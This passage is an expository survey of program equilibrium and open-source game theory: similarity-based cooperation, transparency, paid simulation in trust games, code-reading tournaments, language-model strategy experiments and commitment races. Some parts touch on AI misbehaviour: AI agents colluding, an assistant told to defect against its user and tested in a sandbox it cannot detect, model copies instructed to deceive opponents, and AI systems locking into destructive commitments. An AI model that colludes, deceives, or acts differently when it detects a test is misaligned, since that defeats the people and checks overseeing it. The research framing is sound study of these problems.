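Suppose both programs use the same threshold $\theta$, between 0 and 1. The true difference between them is then 0, and each cooperates with probability $\theta$. If Row lowers its threshold by a small amount $\Delta$, the programs differ by $\Delta$. Column then cooperates with probability $\theta-\Delta$. Row cooperates with probability $\theta-2\Delta$, because it faces both a larger difference and a stricter threshold, so its cooperation falls by twice as much as Column's. Raising the threshold doesn't help Row either, since Row would cooperate as often as before and Column would cooperate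 less often.

Whether Row gains by lowering its threshold depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Row would gain $2\Delta$ and lose $3\Delta$, so it has no reason to deviate. In general, preventing this deviation requires that cooperating raise the other player's payoff by at least twice as much as it lowers the cooperator's own. Any common threshold up to 1 is then an equilibrium, and at 1 both players always cooperate.

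The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier make this harder, because defecting against a cooperator gains 2. If both players always cooperate, Row gains $4\Delta$ and loses $3\Delta$ by lowering the threshold slightly. This incentive disappears only when the common threshold is 2/3 or lower. At 2/3, each player cooperates two times in three and gets about 2.56 on average instead of 3.

Surprisingly, the noise helps sustain cooperation. Without it, Row could set its threshold just below half of Column's. The difference would then be above Row's threshold but below Column's, so Row would defect while Column cooperated. The only cooperative equilibrium without noise has both thresholds at 0, which is equivalent to CliqueBot. With noise, every small change by Row makes Column a little less likely to cooperate. Players can scale their thresholds to match the amount of noise, so the amount doesn't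 matter, but the shape of its distribution does. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so no finite threshold guarantees cooperation. If cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, players with normally distributed errors can cooperate at most half the time.

### What a measure of similarity can sustain

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their minmax values, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. They use Tennenholtz's construction but replace the text comparison with a measure that is 0 if both players submit the designated programs and 1 otherwise.

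A measure built this way may have little to do with similarity. To sustain an agreement in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates two-thirds of the time, the measure must assign a difference of 0 to two dissimilar programs and a difference of 1 to two copies of Row's program.

More natural measures rule out such lopsided agreements in some games. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, gives copies the lowest readings, and lets a player choose any strategy while appearing as different as possible. Suppose also that the game is symmetric and each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Oesterheld and colleagues show that both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Roughly, if one player did worse, that player could submit a copy of the other's program.

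This would remove much of the bargaining problem that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves open, but the condition on payoffs is restrictive. In one counterexample, two players who cooperate must also play a version of Chicken, where one gets 3 and the other gets 1. Similarity gets them to cooperate but does not determine which player gets 3.

### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

An equilibrium is of limited use if ordinary training never finds it, so Oesterheld and colleagues trained small neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network received ten numbers and a noisy measure of how much it differed from the other network, and produced three numbers. One fixed function represented full cooperation and another full defection, and a network's payoffs depended on how close its outputs came to those of each function. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player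 and mutual defection −5.

The networks took turns adjusting their parameters to do better against the other's current version. Starting from random parameters, they generally ended in mutual defection. The average payoff across 26 runs was −5.26, slightly worse than the payoff from perfect defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does something similar, which an opponent with random parameters doesn't.

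The researchers then added a first stage, in which each network learned to do well against a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at low readings and move towards defection at high ones. After the second stage, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs in a run typically differed by only 0.04. As a check, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each final network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved the payoff of the network being changed.

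These results show that training can find such equilibria with substantial help. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but partly unlearned this in the second. LOLA, a method that accounts for how the opponent will learn in response, sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but much less reliably. Only two of 128 combinations of settings led to cooperation that survived further training in at least three of five runs.

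### Labels and hidden changes

The measure of difference has to reflect how the programs choose their actions. Biologists have studied cooperation based on tags, labels that mutants can fake like the green beard. Suppose each player submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a rule that responds to the other player's tag. A player can keep the tag and change the rule to "always defect", and the other player's program can't respond to the change. In every equilibrium, both players therefore defect. (Simulated populations sometimes sustain some cooperation anyway, as new cooperative tags emerge before defectors take over the old ones.)

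Duclaux and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A transparency map $\tau_1$ specifies which distribution Row's program receives for each program that Column could submit, and $\tau_2$ does the same for Column's program. If the players submit $p_1$ and $p_2$, their actions are

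$$p_1(\tau_1(p_2))\quad\text{and}\quad p_2(\tau_2(p_1)).$$

A map that gives the actual program probability 1 restores the ordinary program game. A map that always returns the same distribution reveals nothing, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. What Row's program receives depends only on Column's program, whereas the measure of difference depends on both programs.

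A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit, any distribution it receives and any action they want, they could substitute a program that takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria without randomisation have exactly the same outcomes as in the base game.

The proof is by contradiction. If Row's action in an equilibrium of the program game were not a best reply to Column's, Row could switch to a program that makes the best reply and gives Column's program the same distribution as before. Column's program would then receive the same input and take the same action. Row's new program would also receive the same input as the old one, because Column's program hasn't changed. Row would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column,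 so the two actions are an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, if two actions are an equilibrium of the base game, programs that always take those actions are an equilibrium under any transparency map.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The same result holds if only one player has undetectable deviations. That player must defect in equilibrium, by the first half of the proof, so the other would get 0 by cooperating but at least 1 by submitting DefectBot. A player who wants cooperation therefore has reason to become more transparent as well as to look more closely at the opponent.

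Even a large amount of information can fail to meet this condition. If Column can only run Row's program on a set of test inputs, Row can change what the program does on every other input without changing any test result. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter defection only if a program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

### How sure a program needs to be

A program that receives a distribution over possible opponents needs a rule for acting on it. Duclaux and colleagues build one from an existing program, such as DUPOC. The new program adds up the probabilities of the opponents with which the existing program would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total is at least $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that they call its caution.

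Suppose DUPOC's opponent is another DUPOC with probability 0.6, CooperateBot with probability 0.25 and DefectBot with probability 0.15. DUPOC would cooperate with either of the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. With the lower caution, DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation, since the opponent may be DefectBot.

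The researchers applied this rule to the eight programs from their population simulations at full transparency: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents against simple test programs. Their payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma were 3, 2, 0 and −1. They used two kinds of transparency map, both of which give candidate $q$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{-d(p,q)/T}$$

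when the actual program is $p$. Here $d$ is the distance between the programs, and a lower $T$ concentrates the probability on programs close to $p$. The behavioural maps count the opponents against which two programs act differently. The syntactic maps count how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

To compare the two kinds, the researchers defined a transparency level $t$, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the distribution removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so $t=0.5$ leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. They varied $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. For each combination, they computed all the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

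At full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, players always cooperate. The second is a single equilibrium in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18. In the third, players always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. The next table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

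| Caution | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these values is abrupt. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at $t=0.47$ is mutual defection. At $t=0.48$, full cooperation is an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency because, with anything less, these maps give all eight candidates some probability, and every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them.

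The exact thresholds probably reflect the decision rule more than the information. In both kinds of map, the actual opponent is the most likely candidate whenever $t$ is above 0, because no other program is at distance 0 from it. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent every time, but none of the eight does this. A larger set of programs could have cooperative equilibria at much lower transparency, or could include programs that exploit the cooperators in new ways.

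### Does more transparency always help?

Duclaux and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of whether more transparency always makes more cooperation possible. Extra information helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes the inputs they act on, so an agreement that works under one map may fail under a more informative one. The answer also matters to anyone who wants to prevent cooperation, such as collusion among AI agents.

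Their own experiments contain exceptions. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.9, partly cooperative equilibria exist when $t$ is between 0.34 and 0.37. In this range the simulated populations never settle. They cycle among four programs, and mutual cooperation occurs about a fifth of the time. The equilibria disappear at 0.38, and cooperation returns only at 0.66. Two similar ranges exist at cautions of 0.7 and 0.8.

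The single threshold for full cooperation also depends on the table's assumption that there are no short proofs that a search has failed. Whether such proofs exist is an unsolved problem. If they do, full cooperation at the higher levels of caution can appear at low transparency, vanish, and appear again at high transparency. These cases count against the rule that a higher transparency level $t$ is always better, but they don't settle the theoretical question. The level $t$ is an average, so a map with a higher $t$ may blur a distinction that a map with a lower $t$ made clear.

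### When looking costs something

In both models, information about the opponent is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers a player who can pay to simulate the other and learn its action. In its example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI assistant manage them. If the company has instructed the assistant to cooperate, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the instruction is to defect, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice declines, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she declines in every equilibrium, because the company would probably defect.

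Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox, where it either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to being in one. She then hires it only if it cooperates. This doesn't make the company cooperate every time, because if it did, Alice would have no reason to pay for the simulation, and if she never paid, the company would defect.

In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the company defects, so her expected saving equals the price of simulating when the company defects with probability 0.07. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she trusts it blindly one time in six. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average she gains $16,250 and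 the company gains $25,000.

A lower price for simulation makes the company defect less often. At $1,000, it would defect one time in a hundred. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her probability of simulating depends only on the company's payoffs. Above $20,000, simulation costs more than the deal is worth to Alice, so she declines. The equilibrium in which the company usually defects and Alice declines also exists at every positive price, so offering a simulation doesn't guarantee that the players will benefit.

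Unlike in the program game, the simulating player in this model is not bound to any rule and always makes the best reply to what the simulation shows. That suits the trust game, where Alice wants to hire an honest assistant. Simulation achieves nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply is always to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games. In other games, it can hurt one or both of them. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulating player can benefit. Both can lose if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

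The ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. In one of their games, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1 in the only equilibrium without simulation. If Column knows that Row will simulate, Column switches to an action that would otherwise always be worse for it, and Row's best reply then gives Row 1 and Column 2. Similarly, in Chicken, a driver who is certain to simulate the other and make the best reply will swerve if the other drives straight, so the other can safely drive straight.

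## Trials with submitted programs and language models

Programs written to win a contest look rather different from the ones described so far, most of which theorists wrote to prove a point. Members of the online forum LessWrong held open tournaments in 2013 and 2014. More recently, researchers have run trials in which language models write the programs or interpret strategies written in prose.

### The 2013 tournament

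Each entrant submitted one function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin. The scores fit payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the same score as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected.

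There were 21 entries. The forum post *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists Margaret Sy first with 39 points, rpglover64 second with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT third with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

Luck had a large effect on the results. Three entries were identical CooperateBots, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Quinn had the highest average score at 37.1, followed by selbram at 36.2 and Sy at 35.0. The two coin-tossers fell to sixth and seventh.

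The reruns don't favour cooperation either. Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point. In the official run, selbram's program defected in every game. Selbram had meant it to cooperate with programs that simulated their opponents properly, and had expected more such entries.

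Reading the opponent's code was hard to do well. Most entrants who tried it simply ran the code, but a program that chooses at random can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. One entrant wrote a variant of PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. Another submitted his program despite noticing that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself.

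The tournament is weak evidence about program equilibrium. Nobody could revise a program after seeing the others, and several participants thought that a rerun would favour programs that detected random play and defected against it. The prize also went only to the top scorer, so participants had a reason to lower rivals' scores, which players don't have in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

### Simulation as a built-in tool

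The 2014 tournament spared entrants the hardest programming task. Their programs, now written in Haskell, couldn't read each other's code but could call a built-in function that ran the opponent from any history of play. This function could still go wrong, because a time limit inside a simulation sometimes interfered with the time limit around it. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half was eliminated, and the process repeated until one program won or the remaining ones tied.

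The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times with eleven programs. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. In 963 of the runs, they and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot cooperated throughout the final and tied. These three used similar strategies in which each simulated its opponent's later moves and cooperated if the opponent would punish a defection. In another 32 runs, TatForTit won by defecting against DavidMonRoBot in the second-to-last round.

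Simulation helps with a known problem in repeated games of fixed length. In the last round, the players have no future punishment to fear, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

A fairly simple program can stop this. It cooperates until somebody defects, then always defects. In round 98, it also simulates what its opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100, and if it finds a defection, it defects at once. An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the last two rounds. If the opponent plans to defect later, the program defects first, in round 98. The best reply is to cooperate for all 100 rounds, so two copies of this program are an equilibrium.

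Most of the cooperation in this tournament came from repeated play, though. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation for most of a long match without simulating anything, so the results don't show how well simulation would work in a game played once.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Language models can write and analyse code much faster than the entrants of 2013 could. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand other players' programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers.

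A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name instead of working out what the code does. The researchers therefore made a second version of the programs without comments or meaningful class names, and a third in which random strings replaced every name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models.

| | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
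|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Names made little difference to the better models, so those models were probably following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step helped every model that was tested both with and without it. Programs that randomise were significantly harder to classify, as they had been for the 2013 entrants.

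Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that transparent code is a workable basis for cooperation, because an agent that can tell whether its opponent is conditionally cooperative can decide to reciprocate. But their test doesn't measure whether an agent can tell this. The correct answer is the same for CooperateBot and tit-for-tat, because both cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. A player deciding whether it is safe to defect needs to know which of the two it faces. The test also avoids the circularity that makes program games difficult, since the always-cooperating opponent's behaviour is fixed in advance.

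### The programs that Kimi K2 wrote

In the second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, both copies described a strategy in prose and turned it into a Python program, and the programs then played ten rounds of a base game. Each program received the other's source code as input. Before writing its next program, each copy could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far.

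The base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers gave each copy of the model one of three objectives. Some copies had only to maximise their payoff. Cooperative copies had to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive copies could mislead the opponent, including in how they presented their code. Each pairing played ten runs.

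All three types generally earned most against cooperative copies. The other two types exploited the cooperative copies only moderately, and the deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers did best.

GPT-4o then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative copies mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes borrowed the opponent's logic. Deceptive copies made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency. One deceptive copy wrote a Coin Game program that tried each possible move, simulated a greedy reply by the opponent and chose the move with the best resulting score.

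The most informative result for open-source game theory is that the programs' use of each other's code fell sharply after the first meta-round, as measured by tracing how far the opponent's text influenced each program while it ran. The model still responded to its opponent by rewriting its program between meta-rounds, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of later programs to be independent of the opponent's last one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Those variants cooperate because the game is repeated, and they would work just as well if the source code were secret.

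Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also ask which objective would survive in a population where types with above-average payoffs become more common. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $A$ is the table of average payoffs, the shares change according to

$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ax\big],$$

where the bracket is the type's payoff minus the population average. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

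The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, which seems too generous because the population model compares only three sets of instructions given to one language model. Some other program might do better against the winners. As in the simulated populations of proof-based programs, the result depends on which types the researchers include. The experiment shows that Kimi K2 can write programs that cooperate and defend themselves in two games. The prediction test covers only models available by 2025.

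### Strategies written in prose

If a model is going to summarise the opponent's program anyway, players could submit summaries instead of programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) is based on this idea. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes them all. The dictator's strategy is a short document in ordinary English. A language model reads it together with the recipient's document and decides what the dictator does. The document binds its author as a program would, because the author can't change course afterwards.

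An amount $v$ is worth $\ln(1+v)$ to a player, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Every strategy plays every other in both roles. Over the two rounds, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, it gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. The pair of rounds is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, but one favorable to cooperation, because a player gains 0.68 by taking instead of sharing and gains 3.43, about five times as much, when the other player shares.

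The first tournament had nine strategies, and each also played against itself. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | shares with anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | shares with cooperators that aren't "overly generous" | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | treats the recipient as the recipient would treat Generous | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | shares with strategies that reciprocate | 56.30 |
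| Anti-exploiter | shares with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | shares if copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | shares if the recipient's own decisions depend on whom it meets | 52.86 |
| Generous | always shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | always takes | 40.43 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones, and Glass reports that conditional cooperation does well over a wide range of payoffs. The second- and third-placed strategies go beyond reciprocity by responding to how the recipient treats others. They also conflict with each other, since the coalition takes from Generous because generosity benefits defectors, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from Generous.

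Glass modelled a population in which a strategy's share grows exponentially with its payoff. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator each making up a third of the population, and Generous nearly disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous both survived. The population could contain only the nine documents, so none of these clauses evolved during the trial. A population of Selfish players is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a stable outcome of this model.

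### What ambiguous wording does to a commitment

Strategies written in prose avoid CliqueBot's problem with extra spaces, because a model can recognise the same policy in different words. But the commitment depends on how the model reads it. When Mirror meets Mirror, the two documents are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Mirror's cooperation with itself therefore depends on the judge's decision, which happened to be sharing, whereas FairBot's follows from Löb's theorem. Glass calls this a disposition of the arena and not of the strategy. Chivalry avoids this circularity because it depends on how the recipient would treat Generous, whose behaviour is fixed.

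As a check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78, respectively. The disagreements were over the vaguest clauses. One disagreement was about whether the coalition should punish Anti-exploiter and Universalizability for subsidising exploiters. The first judge ruled that the coalition would take from both, even though neither shares with Selfish, and that both would keep sharing with the coalition.

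These two decisions strongly affected the ranking. If the judge had read the coalition's document as sharing with both strategies, each strategy would have gained 3.43 and tied with Mirror for first place, while the coalition would have lost 1.35 and dropped from second to joint fourth. The vague phrase "overly generous" therefore helps the coalition by letting it take from strategies that reject defectors.

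An author who wants others to share has to write for the judge as well as for the other players. A recipient whose document is misread loses about five times as much as a dictator who misjudges someone. A clause that several readers would apply differently is a weaker commitment than the same rule in code, even if the tournament enforces every decision. Glass's evidence on this point comes from three models from 2026 and documents that weren't designed to mislead them. An opponent with more to gain could write a document that sounds reciprocal to the judge but contains an exception.

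### Agents that learn to propose and commit

Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, avoid both code and prose. Their agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the environment supplies a commitment device. Each step of the game has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
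3. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. If anyone refuses, every agent chooses its action freely.

This avoids the regress of commitments that refer to commitments, because the proposals are already fixed when the agents decide whether to accept them. The agents have to reveal only their next action, not their strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both propose to cooperate. An agent gets 3 if both commit, and 1 if it refuses and both then defect. An agent gains nothing by proposing to defect, because the other refuses the plan. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and that no other equilibrium is better for either player. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent's commitment has no effect if the other always refuses.

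Zhu and colleagues' learning method accounts for how a proposal changes the other agents' willingness to commit. An agent can use the others' actual decision rules or estimate them from behaviour. An added training term steers agents towards proposals that the others have reason to accept. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on one-shot, repeated and longer sequential dilemmas. They report that their agents learned faster and earned higher rewards than agents that learn independently, agents that sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents with a mediator. These alternatives differ in the arrangements available to the agents as well as in how they learn, so the advantage can't be attributed to the learning method alone.

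The trained agents are small, specialised systems, and the environment always enforces agreed plans. The device also works best where the players want the same plan. In Chicken, each driver could propose to drive straight and reject any plan in which the other doesn't swerve. The drivers would then reject every proposal and play the ordinary game without having settled who swerves.

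## Commitment races and why transparency does not end them

A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, so each driver wants to do it first and has little time to think. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that capable agents could rush into disastrous commitments in this way. Programs that read each other can make their commitments depend on one another, but whoever writes a program still has to choose it without knowing what the other side will submit, so the race moves to that choice.

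### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. He calls them cowards because they ignore history and give in whenever that is now their best option, even if someone maliciously arranged things to make it so. He also calls them bullies because they are just as ready to threaten anyone they expect to yield and not retaliate.

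Reputation normally limits both tendencies. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even a purely calculating child may refuse. This effect is weaker when a single encounter has very high stakes or when nobody else will hear about it.

An agent that commits first can largely control one that commits later. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and one commits to fighting unless it gets 90%. The other must then choose between 10% and a fight, and it takes the 10%. Its only defence would have been to commit beforehand to refusing such demands. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, whether to make such demands or to resist them.

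Agents that commit early know less about the world and one another when they do. All of them would gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little before the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or leave it to grow. Both do well if they leave it for a long time, but each would rather take it one turn before the other does, and by that reasoning the first player takes it on the first turn.

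Kokotajlo argues that agents cannot rely on their intelligence to see the danger and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to be early makes them commit before they have thought about the right things, however intelligent they later become. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who luckily had no way to bind herself to do it.

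### What counts as first

Suppose Column throws out the steering wheel at noon, and Row, who is too far away to see this, does the same at five past. Committing first doesn't help Column, because Row chose without knowing about it. Now suppose Row had worked out the day before that Column was certain to throw out the wheel. Row then plans to swerve, although Column hasn't done anything yet.

Being "first" in a commitment race depends on what each agent has learned when it chooses. In Kokotajlo's description, each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own subjective timeline, and a consequentialist gives way at any point to the commitments it has learned about so far. Two agents can both be first in this sense if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, so two players of Chicken can both commit to driving straight and crash.

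An agent can learn about a commitment without observing it, by running the other agent's code or reasoning about what someone in the other's position would do. Thinking about an opponent is therefore risky, as is being known to simulate the other driver in Chicken. This risk gives agents a reason to bind themselves before they think about each other, and it seems to favour simple agents over clever ones. For example, a stone with a demand carved on it never yields because it can't predict anything, and anyone who can predict this has to work around it.

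A driver could also refuse to look. If Row wears a blindfold, Column gains nothing by throwing out the wheel. But Column has to know about the blindfold in time, so putting it on is itself a commitment that works best early. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they are playing ordinary Chicken again and may still crash.

### Two standards of fairness

Commitments can lead to disaster even when they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One might count any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

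Both solutions are defensible ways to divide a gain. Nash's maximises the product of the two players' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have obtained. Suppose the two systems are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives each system 50, which makes the product of their gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 66.7 and the second 33.3, because the first could have obtained at most 100 and the second at most 50.

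If each system has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7. Each treats its own demand as fair and the other's as an attack, and each has committed to punishing attacks.

### Earlier models of the same problem

Economists studied such clashes long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. Vincent Crawford (1982) showed that when both bargainers try this, they can end in an impasse even if both are rational. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) assumed that an attempt to commit slightly reduces the player's payoff and succeeds only with probability $q$ below 1. When the reduction is small enough, their model predicts that both players try to commit and clash with probability $q^2$.

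A simple version shows why. Two players are dividing 100 units. If neither has committed, they split evenly. A committed player gets everything from an uncommitted one, and two committed players get nothing. Suppose Column attempts to commit. If the attempt succeeds, Row gets nothing either way, so only the case in which it fails matters to Row's decision. Row then gets 50 without a commitment and 100 with one. Attempting to commit therefore raises Row's average payoff by

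$$q(1-q)\cdot 50,$$

which is 8 units for $q=0.8$. If an attempt costs less than that, both players try, and they clash 64% of the time.

### Why conditional programs still clash

Unlike in a program game, a commitment in these models can't depend on the other side's commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that allowing conditional commitments doesn't remove the problem. Their example is the choice among three meeting times described earlier, which they call the Scheduling Game. In this game, two people delegate the choice to AI assistants.

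| | Column: Slot 1 | Column: Slot 2 | Column: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two fixed choices that miss each other can't be a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to their own beliefs. Let $\beta_i$ be the probabilities that player $i$ assigns to the other player's possible programs. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program $p_i^*$ satisfies

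$$p_i^*\in\arg\max_{p_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_j\sim\beta_i}\,U_i(p_i,p_j).$$

In words, no other program has a higher expected payoff given what player $i$ believes. The beliefs may be wrong.

Column might submit a stubborn program, "always Slot 2", or a cautious one. The cautious program also picks Slot 2, unless Row's text is "always Slot 1", in which case it picks Slot 1. Column has good reason to consider the cautious program, since it secures Column's favourite slot if Row yields and avoids a clash if Row won't. Row has the corresponding programs with the slots exchanged. The table gives Row's payoffs.

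| Row's program | Column is stubborn | Column is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn ("always Slot 1") | 0 | 3 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0 |
| Yielding ("always Slot 2") | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Row thinks Column will submit the cautious program with probability $b$ and the stubborn one otherwise. The stubborn program then gives Row $3b$ on average. No other program can give Row more than 1, because Column's cautious program yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1". Row should therefore submit the stubborn program if $b$ is above 1/3. If Column reasons the same way about Row, both submit stubborn programs, one assistant picks Slot 1, the other picks Slot 2, and both people get 0.

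Both programs could read the other's full text, but this didn't help because neither author had written a program that used this ability. A cautious program does use it, and gives way when it reads that its opponent is stubborn. This avoids a clash but rewards stubbornness. Two cautious programs still clash, because neither finds in the other the text that would make it yield.

Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement, so the example proves that such a clash is possible, not that it is common. Still, the beliefs behind it aren't foolish. The cautious program is Column's best reply if Row is either stubborn or yielding, and yielding is Row's best reply if Column is stubborn. So each program in the story is a best reply to programs that are themselves best replies to something. The players could know that everyone is rational and still miss their meeting.

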